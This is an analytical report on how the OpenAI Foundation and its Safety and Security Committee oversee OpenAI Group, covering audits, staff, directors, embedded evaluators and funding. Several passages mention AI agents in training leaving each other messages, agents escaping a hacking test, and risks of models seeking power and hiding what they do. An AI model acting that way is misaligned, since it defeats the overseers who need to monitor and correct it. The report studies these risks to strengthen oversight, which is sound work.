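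He expects three benefits at an AI developer. Auditors could find safety practices that do not work, for instance by sitting in on discussions of test results or checking whether staff follow the company's safety framework in substance as well as in form. They could give directors a more accurate picture than executives do. They could also receive reports from worried employees. Because auditors work inside the company, an employee could show them sensitive material with less risk of breaching confidentiality. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of such a breach.

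Schuett also describes the limits of internal audit. Audits create friction and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company. Senior managers can also capture the auditors through informal influence, so he wants outside reviewers as well. The benefits also depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett writes that it is difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed in OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

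His evidence for the benefits comes from studies of other industries, which associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. When he wrote, no leading AI developer appeared to have an audit function that researchers could study. Stelling and colleagues later found that seven of the twelve companies' safety frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft's scored highest, at 50 percent. These scores measure what companies commit to in writing, so a company with a low score may still have auditors.

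Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of a model's behavior, of the systems around it, and of how the company makes decisions. An audit of the systems checks whether logs and monitors work in live use. It is meant to find gaps before they cause harm, such as the missing monitoring of the hacking tests in the Hugging Face incident.

Auditors would have been much less useful once the trouble began. Even the fast reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, and the break-in came a little over six weeks after staff first saw agents on the internet. An audit limited to decision-making could also have missed the problem. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but hackers exploited known software flaws that it had not repaired.

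Companies can employ their own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Gomez and colleagues prefer a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The most secret material can then stay with employees, while the outsiders add skill and credibility. Gomez and colleagues also warn against letting people audit controls they recently helped to design.

A company that belongs to a charity is harder to oversee because its auditors report to the company's board, which at OpenAI would be the board of OpenAI Group. The SSC's chair would see any safety audit that reached OpenAI Group's directors, but the committee would have no say in what the auditors examined. The Foundation could ask that the SSC approve the safety part of the yearly audit plan, that it receive the reports at the same time as the company's directors, and that no one dismiss the head of audit without its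 consent. Internal auditors could then do much of the detailed checking, and the charity could keep its own staff small.

### What is known about the Foundation's staff

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it did find several hires for grantmaking and general operations. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI, and it could have missed oversight staff because charities don't have to announce everyone they hire.

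Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and said it was hiring for more than 20 roles, naming posts in grantmaking, recruitment and program management. By late November it listed 14 open posts, among them an accountant, a head of communications and a head of AI for Alzheimer's. None was for a lawyer, and no title mentioned oversight of OpenAI Group. The closest was a program officer for AI model safety, but that job is in the AI resilience program, which makes grants.

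The Foundation does not seem to have found a chief executive either. It announced a search for an executive director in March, and Inside Philanthropy reported in mid-2026 that the seat was still empty. The five items that follow Paul Christiano's appointment in the OpenAI Foundation's news list are about grants and programs. Filling the post might not help with oversight, because Inside Philanthropy describes the job as running the philanthropy, while Not For Private Gain calls for someone who is independent of the company and can supervise its safety decisions.

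Two directors testified about this in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain quotes both. A lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, saying that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

Taylor was asked about research, and a charity can supervise a laboratory without running one, so the answer was not an admission that the Foundation lacks oversight staff. But Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, described it without mentioning its most important legal task, which is to check whether the company ensures safety. A board that thinks of its charity as a grantmaker will tend to hire grantmakers, and the Foundation has hired them.

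The best evidence that a board may not need its own staff is Zico Kolter's testimony that the SSC had delayed model releases without resistance from OpenAI. The SSC is a committee of part-time directors with no known staff. It needed few resources to delay them because the company had to come to it for approval. A director can notice that a test result is missing and withhold approval until it arrives.

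Discovering that a complete-looking file is wrong takes more work. Kolter's answers do not show whether the SSC has ever found such an error, or whether the delays made the models safer. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything expensive. Kolter testified before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

On this evidence, the Foundation probably employs nobody whose main job is to oversee OpenAI Group. The SSC may well have help from staff lent by the company. They would let the committee do more work, but they would depend on the company for their pay and careers. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many people work for the committee, who employs them and who can dismiss them.

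### An owner with a professional staff: the Novo Nordisk Foundation

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a Danish nonprofit that controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. A separate company, Novo Holdings, manages the foundation's investments, so the foundation does not leave the supervision of its companies to part-time directors. Novo Holdings' chief executive, Kasim Kutay, also sits on Novo Nordisk's board. He does well on the four questions because he does not owe his job to Novo Nordisk's managers.

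In 2025 the foundation used its power to change Novo Nordisk's board. The company replaced its chief executive that summer as it tried to revive sales of Wegovy. According to Fortune (2025), Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who chaired the foundation, then joined the company's board as an observer. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its board and the foundation could not agree on the board's future. The directors had proposed adding a few new skills while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. Because the foundation controlled most of the votes, the chair, the vice chair and five independent directors agreed to leave. Only Kutay and four directors elected by employees stayed.

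The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) had replacements ready and proposed Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong as vice chair on the same day. Novo Holdings, which Sørensen had chaired since 2018, named his successor there and described his new post as temporary. Shareholders approved the change on 14 November. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's directors appointed two interim chief executives in one weekend.

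The foundation's voting majority probably mattered more than the preparation, impressive as that was. With a majority but no staff, the foundation could still have replaced the board, though perhaps with worse candidates. The public statements do not show how much Novo Holdings contributed to the decision. The foundation also had an easier task than OpenAI's directors, because it was replacing directors rather than a popular chief executive, and it wanted the company to earn more, as other shareholders did.

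Some investors still objected. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reports that CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the new directors and that the manager of Norway's oil fund abstained. Sørensen then chaired both the foundation and the company. An owner that makes its own chair the company's chair can learn a great deal about the company, but it has one fewer person who can judge the company from outside.

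The Deccan Herald describes the dispute as a disagreement over strategy. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Novo Nordisk had betrayed a charitable purpose, or that the foundation was willing to give up profit for one. The episode is therefore good evidence that a nonprofit with professional staff can protect an investment, but little evidence that it can protect a mission. Showing that would take a case where the foundation made the company give up profit, for example by selling a drug for less or withdrawing one that sold well.

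Like Novo Holdings, the OpenAI Foundation could employ full-time professionals who have a place in the company's boardroom, but it would need to give them a different job. Investment managers watch sales, costs and competitors. They could have learned from a company's accounts that Wegovy was in trouble, but not that agents in a training run were leaving each other messages.

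## Expertise, time and independence of directors

Directors need some knowledge of AI, enough free time to pursue doubts, and no strong personal interest in the outcome of their decisions. For example, a director who reads that isolated AI agents have been leaving each other messages needs to understand why that is alarming. Staff can explain it, but the director must still decide whether to believe the company's assurance that the problem is over, and whether to delay work that investors want to continue.

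### What directors must know and what they can hire

A board can hire people to run tests, read logs and explain results, but the directors must decide for themselves whom to believe. Directors with no technical knowledge choose their experts by reputation. When two experts disagree, they tend to side with the more senior one, who probably works for the company. Directors need to be able to ask whether a test would have detected a danger and to notice when the answer is evasive, but they don't need to know how to train a model.

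Directors also have to decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear for the sake of an earlier release, because engineers can estimate the risk but have no special authority on whether it is worth taking.

Technical knowledge of AI helps a director spot what is missing from a test report. People who have managed other dangerous technologies, such as aircraft, reactors or new drugs, know how organizations get used to warnings that have not yet been followed by harm. A former head of safety at an airline who knew little about the models might still have asked why OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026. Skill in running a board includes getting a straight answer from a chief executive, keeping a proper record and knowing when to call a lawyer.

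Great scientists may lack experience in board matters. OpenAI's board in 2023 included Ilya Sutskever, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, who later blamed the way the board dismissed Sam Altman partly on such inexperience. Few people have all the experience needed to oversee an AI developer, but a committee of five can have it between them.

### Evidence from bank boards

There are too few AI developers to measure whether expert directors improve oversight of them. Banks have been studied more. They take risks that outsiders can hardly see, the public bears part of the losses, and the 2008 crisis tested hundreds of banks at once.

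Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, compared the biographies of nearly 600 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks with the banks' losses. Boards with less experience of finance and management presided over larger losses, and state-owned banks had the least experienced boards and the largest losses. But state-owned banks also differed from private ones in their business and their politics, and 29 banks are too few to reliably separate the effects of these differences from the effect of board experience.

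In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and approved of them, because a bank's shareholders keep the profits of risky lending while deposit insurers and taxpayers bear part of the losses.

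Both results make sense if expertise mainly makes directors better at pursuing the goals they already have. An expert director who wants OpenAI to reach the market first could use their expertise to explain away a worrying test result.

Independence also had a mixed record. In *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns. One reason was that these boards raised more new capital during the crisis, which protected lenders at the shareholders' expense. Investors could count this as a failure, but a charity might want directors who make the company safer even when doing so hurts shareholders.

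The most encouraging evidence concerns directors supported by strong staff. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored just over 70 large US bank holding companies on risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive with pay close to the chief executive's, and if its risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) also found that banks did better in the crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive.

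All these studies report correlations. A bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious. A director's CV is also a crude measure of what they understand. Most of the outcomes studied are financial results for shareholders, whereas the OpenAI Foundation must consider harm to everyone else.

### How much time directors have

Expertise is of little use if a committee seldom meets. Henry Kaufman, an economist famous for his gloomy forecasts, chaired the finance and risk committee of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008. The committee met twice in 2006 and twice in 2007.

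After the financial crisis, David Walker's review of British bank governance (2009) recommended that outside directors of a major bank commit at least 30 to 36 days a year. An SSC member who gave the committee 16 hours a month would commit only 24 eight-hour days a year.

Directors' other commitments reduce the time they have for this work. Fich and Shivdasani's *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006) found that, among large American firms from 1989 to 1995, those where most outside directors held three or more board seats were less profitable and less likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor results. Yet Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013) found that busy directors added value at newly listed companies, which need advice and contacts more than supervision. OpenAI Group is preparing for a listing, so it may benefit from busy directors, even though they have too little time for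 the Foundation's work.

### Who sits on OpenAI's two boards

The critics are right that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* names the nine people on the Foundation's board at the time of the restructuring. Larry Summers left in November 2025, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September, bringing it to eleven. Only Christiano and Zico Kolter have no vote on the company's board.

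The information on business interests in the table comes mainly from Obsolete, Not For Private Gain and the *OpenAI Report Card*, which are all critical of OpenAI.

| Foundation director | Background | Votes on company's board | Outside business interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Software executive | Yes | Runs Sierra, an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Over $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI |
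| Adam D'Angelo | Software executive | Yes | Runs Quora; owns shares in Cerebras, a chip supplier |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician and drug developer | Yes | None that the critics name |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Yes | None that the critics name |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | Runs a business that could gain from OpenAI's growth |
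| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former Sony executive | Yes | None that the critics name |
| David Vélez | Founder of the bank Nubank | Yes | His company is an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Yes | His company is an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist | No, observer | Co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | No, observer | None that the critics name |

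Many of the board's members have general governance skills. Two have also managed dangerous work outside AI, Nakasone in cyber warfare and Desmond-Hellmann in cancer drugs. But both specialists in AI safety are only observers at the company.

The overlap extends to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If all four still serve, three of them are also directors of the company they oversee.

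### Business interests and who counts as independent

The most serious of these interests are shares in OpenAI's suppliers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California, while Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo held stakes in the chipmaker. Altman also owns about $1.7 billion of Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before any listing.

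The report card calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The directors' stakes alone do not prove that, because OpenAI needs chips and power from someone and the terms may have been fair. It depends on who negotiated and approved each contract, and whether the interested directors stayed out of it. D'Angelo's stake still puts him in an awkward position as a member of the SSC, because a long halt to a model could reduce OpenAI's demand for chips and, with it, the value of his shares.

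California's conditions require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or have any relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise his or her judgment, so the board's directors decide whether their colleagues qualify.

Directors' own judgment of who is independent can differ greatly from an outsider's. Obsolete argued in October 2025 that four of OpenAI's eight directors plausibly failed the test for independence, Altman because he is an employee and Taylor, Ogunlesi and D'Angelo because of their businesses. By the same standard, Vélez and Vince would also fail, leaving only three of today's nine directors independent, when the conditions require at least five.

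That standard is probably too strict, since so many large companies now buy from OpenAI. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rule on business ties, a director is not independent if his or her employer has paid the listed firm, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2 percent of the employer's revenue in a year, whichever is greater. The head of a bank with revenue of $20 billion could therefore count as independent while the bank paid OpenAI $400 million a year.

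It would be more useful to ask how much a director's business would suffer if OpenAI halted a model or took offense. A large bank can switch suppliers, but a young company like Sierra, which sells AI agents to businesses, may have more to lose. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to publish which directors it considers independent and by what standard.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. The OpenAI Foundation emphasized his experience under two administrations at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Because the Center has tested OpenAI's models, he will have to keep the two roles separate if he stays in his post there.

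In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of people permanently losing control of AI in the very near term. He argued that companies might soon automate AI research, and that each generation of models could then speed up work on the next. Developers also train their agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years, and stressed that these numbers were personal beliefs and did not come from a model.

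He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* is more critical, saying the appointment looked more like a public relations move than "proactive governance". The appointment came during the uproar over Hugging Face, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board.

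The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity, and its agreement with California required it to appoint someone. But a company interested only in its image could have chosen a director who would not say, on the day of the appointment, that its industry was risking catastrophe. The SSC now has two members who can read a technical report critically and check each other's judgment, and whether they can persuade the other members matters more than OpenAI's motives.

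Christiano wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior and results they can verify. The SSC's work is hard to judge that way because the public does not know which models the committee has delayed.

### Should the two boards share directors?

One argument for shared directors is that a director of the company sees its papers and can inspect its records, while a separate charity board would have to ask for them.

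OpenAI's history suggests that overlapping boards are less of an advantage than they seem. When ChatGPT launched, one board governed both the charity and the company, yet directors learned of the launch from Twitter.

Speed is a better argument for sharing directors. If the company needed a new chief executive within a weekend, shared directors could act for both organizations in one meeting, while two separate boards would have to brief and persuade each other. Sharing directors adds little speed to the safety veto, though, because the SSC can decide without the full board.

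Separate boards may also quarrel, as those of the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk did in 2025. If the same people had sat on both boards, they might have agreed sooner but chosen the wrong strategy.

The main argument against overlap between the two boards is that shared directors must judge their own decisions. For example, OpenAI Group's board might approve a budget that leaves too few people to monitor internal tests. If AI agents later escaped from a test, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would have to decide whether a board they also sit on had neglected safety.

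The legal conflict is milder than it looks because the company's directors must also consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the Foundation directors' duty to the mission partly compensates for the overlap because the attorneys general can enforce it. But that duty does not remove directors' ordinary reluctance to admit a mistake.

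Overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power over appointments more than any of its other powers. Page Hedley, another former employee and an organizer of Not For Private Gain, made this point when the boards were identical except for Kolter. Nine of the eleven Foundation directors now also sit on the company's board, so when they vote on removing a company director, they are voting on a colleague or on themselves. The other two don't have enough votes to remove a director on their own.

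The Foundation can stay informed with fewer than nine shared directors. One executive from the investment company of Novo Nordisk's owner sat on Novo Nordisk's board. If six of the Foundation's eleven directors served only the charity, they would have a majority, and the other five could still supply information and help in an emergency. The Foundation would need to find four more such directors, who would have to be qualified, free of ties to OpenAI and willing to do a demanding job.

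### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separates the overseers from the company's board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in September 2023, has five trustees, who own no shares in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the share of directors it can elect rises in stages to a majority.

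Anthropic chose the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust after a long search: Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health charities; Zach Robinson, who ran a charity in the effective altruism movement; and Paul Christiano, who then led an alignment research center. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither management nor investors pick later trustees.

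All five original trustees had demanding jobs elsewhere. Matheny left in December 2023 because of possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the government. Within eight months of the announcement, the trust had lost the two trustees who knew most about AI. Its later recruits included Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice.

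Anthropic's trustees need less technical knowledge than the SSC because they choose directors and do not review models. They are entitled to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business, which would cover a merger but not necessarily agents escaping from a test. To judge whether a director they elected was neglecting safety, they would need information from sources other than that director and the management. Anthropic's public description includes little about what staff or advisers the trustees have.

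The trustees' known decisions so far are all board appointments. They elected Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. *Time* had reported that they would be able to choose a majority of the board by November 2024, but their appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when they added Vas Narasimhan, head of the drugmaker Novartis. The trust thus left part of its formal power unused for well over a year, perhaps because it was searching carefully or because it lacked time and staff.

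The trust's power is also limited in a way that the OpenAI Foundation's is not, because a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how large that majority must be.

A stock market listing would make shareholders' power to change Anthropic's trust more important. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for one. A listing could protect the trust, since thousands of scattered shareholders rarely vote together in the numbers needed to change it, and a prospectus would have to explain the trust's terms to investors. But if a few large funds held most of the votes, they could threaten to change the trust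 whenever its directors put safety ahead of growth.

### Experts on loan: the embedded assessments

A board with few technical experts can also draw on outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups whose staff would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

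| Group | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
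| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Evaluators who work inside the company can examine models long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Early access is an advantage for the SSC, whose best-documented work is reviewing models before release.

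But the client is OpenAI, not the SSC. OpenAI signed the agreements and set the areas for study. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI also approves individual staff and decides whether they may see more than the agreement promised. Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

In Transluce's pilot, disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, and can then go to its executives and the SSC. Transluce can also raise concerns with the SSC directly. The SSC should learn more than the public, because Transluce will give it the complete findings, while OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public version and forbids it to publish results about internal-only models.

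Such restrictions are common. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's wider principles for assessors also give developers time to fix problems before publication. These limits protect trade secrets and security, and they do the SSC little harm as long as it receives the full version.

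Limits on what the assessors can see are more damaging. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

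Those rules would have mattered in May 2026, when one team at OpenAI knew about the agents' messages but the people who later led the response did not. An assessor might have learned of the messages by reading staff discussions, but might never have met anyone on that team if limited to a list of approved contacts. After the October dismissals, an employee may also hesitate to approach an outsider if the company must be told.

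OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the program, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

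By early December, Apollo was objecting that it had not received even the narrower access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had agreed to assess models across training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI's Mark Chen said the statement mischaracterized the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and was an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

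Chen referred to "initial access", so Apollo may get more later. But four months is a short time, and Nightingale's researchers warned that the current limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Someone who has seen only one stage of one model's training cannot tell whether models misbehave when OpenAI's own staff use them.

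Neither report of the dispute mentions the SSC. Kolter and Christiano have the expertise to judge how much evidence Apollo needs, but they have no vote on the board of the company that is withholding it. The committee could ask Apollo and OpenAI what evidence each of Apollo's questions requires, and decline to rely on the results until OpenAI supplies it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. The findings would carry considerable weight if the SSC refused to approve a release until Apollo had finished its work.

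## Money for oversight

OpenAI chose the four groups of embedded evaluators and agreed on the terms of their work. If the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) wanted an evaluator of its own, someone would have to pay for it. The SSC belongs to one of the richest charities in the world, but the charity's wealth doesn't guarantee the committee a budget.

### Wealth, cash and a budget

The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity in the operating company, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The Foundation has more assets than any other American charity, including Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome, which reported on an OpenAI tax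 filing that The New York Times obtained.

The value of a charity's shares in an unlisted company is only an estimate of what they would sell for, and its overseers need cash to pay lawyers and investigators. Even a charity with plenty of cash may not give its overseers a budget they can spend without anyone else's approval. Oversight depends most on this budget, because whoever approves each expense learns of an inquiry before it starts and can refuse to pay for it.

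The Foundation should be able to sell some of its shares for cash without much difficulty. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in a deal completed in August 2026, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation could sell on similar terms, but the deal shows that OpenAI's shares can be sold before a stock market listing.

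The charity had much less money before the restructuring. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the charity's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it created its for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 therefore probably had little money of their own for an investigation, unlike today's directors.

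### What the Foundation spends, and on what

In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. Nearly all of it seems to have come from the People-First AI Fund, which announced $40.5 million in grants to community nonprofits that December. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, called this "an embarrassingly small amount" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

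Spending has since grown quickly. In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Taylor, announced plans to invest at least $1 billion over the next year (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). ITHome reported in December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. A tax filing for 2025 could not include those payments, so the figures presumably come from the Foundation itself.

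The Foundation has not announced any sum for overseeing OpenAI Group. Its March plan covers life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programs. The item closest to oversight is AI model safety, which funds independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Those grants could produce tests that the SSC later uses, but they do not pay for investigators who work for the committee. The Foundation now lists life sciences, AI resilience and civil society as its priority programs. It appointed Paul Christiano to the SSC in September without mentioning a budget or staff for the committee.

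The money could exist without appearing in any of these places. A charity may count its board's lawyers and advisers as administration, and if OpenAI Group lends staff to the SSC for free, the cost appears in the company's accounts. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told Beaty that tax forms are a poor way to show how far OpenAI's activities serve its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish specific figures for its support for the SSC, so that outsiders can follow them from year to year. OpenAI could do this in one line of an annual report.

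### Could the Foundation afford an oversight office?

As an illustration, if the Foundation hired 30 specialists in AI safety, security, auditing and law at $700,000 each, including benefits and overheads, they would cost $21 million a year. The table compares that cost with several larger and smaller sums.

| Sum | Amount | $21 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's interests in OpenAI, end of 2025 | $167 billion | 0.013% |
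| Foundation's planned spending in the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | At most 2.1% |
| Foundation's grants in 2025 | About $41 million | About 51% |
| The charity's grants in 2024 | $7.6 million | About 276% |

The $700,000 estimate may be too low for people whom AI companies also want to hire. Doubling it would bring the cost to $42 million, still only about 0.025 percent of the Foundation's paper wealth. Computing power for tests could cost more than the staff, but OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its models for free.

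In 2024 an office of this size would have cost almost three times what the charity gave away, so a lack of money would have been a believable reason not to have one. The Foundation can now commit $1 billion to grants in a year, so it can afford 30 specialists and could certainly start with five. If it has no oversight office, the likelier reasons are that it cannot find suitable people, that its directors think the SSC manages well enough without one, or that they see the Foundation as a grantmaker.

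Critics also complain that the Foundation gives too little. US law requires most large private foundations to pay out 5 percent of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would have been more than $8 billion at the end of 2025, but the rule does not apply to it because it is legally a public charity. Not For Private Gain calls the slow pace surprising, given that OpenAI's leaders expect AGI soon. A higher payout might do a lot of good, but the directors could meet a payout target entirely with grants and spend nothing on oversight.

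The full board controls how the Foundation spends its money, and most of the directors also serve the company. Not For Private Gain warns that charitable funds may end up paying for things the company would otherwise buy. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies. The Foundation may simply have thought it was a good cause. But if the same directors also had to approve each of the SSC's expenses, people with duties to the company could decide how thoroughly the committee examined the company.

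### A charity that gains when the company grows

The Foundation's wealth creates a conflict of its own, because a safety decision that lowers the value of OpenAI Group also lowers the value of the charity. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presented this link as an advantage, because OpenAI's success raises the value of the Foundation's stake and so pays for more philanthropy.

If halting a major model reduced the company's value by 2 percent, the Foundation's equity would lose about $2.8 billion, based on its value at the end of 2025. That amount would cover nearly three years of grants at the rate planned in March, or more than 130 years of the illustrative oversight office. Even a director who owns no shares might hesitate over such a loss because they hope to fund a treatment for Alzheimer's disease.

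The rights to further shares may make the conflict worse. Under the restructuring, the Foundation is due more shares if OpenAI Group reaches a certain valuation, and the $26.8 billion in rights probably reflects that agreement. If the company were close to that valuation, a halt that kept it just below could cost the charity far more than the fall in the share price alone.

On its plain meaning, the mission-only rule for safety decisions also bars OpenAI Group's directors from considering the Foundation's endowment, because the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director could argue that money for medical research serves the mission, and so consider the share price. OpenAI could prevent this by stating that, for safety decisions, the mission does not include the Foundation's income.

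The endowment can also encourage caution. An accident that drove away customers or led to large lawsuits would hurt the Foundation too. Unlike an investor who plans to sell next year, the Foundation also has reason to care about the company's value decades from now. This incentive is much weaker for harm to other people that the company would not have to pay for, or for a catastrophe that no lawsuit could put right.

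### Ways to weaken the conflict

The Foundation could sell shares and buy other investments. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, plans to press for this to protect against a collapse in AI valuations, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. The danger is real, since EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections.

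Diversifying would do more to protect the grants than to resolve the conflict. If the Foundation had sold half its equity at the end of 2025, a 2 percent fall in the value of the rest would still have cost it $1.4 billion. It would also have given up half of any future growth, and a large sale might have lowered the price if investors thought the best-informed owner had lost confidence. With fewer ordinary shares, the Foundation would find it harder to stop other shareholders from voting out a director.

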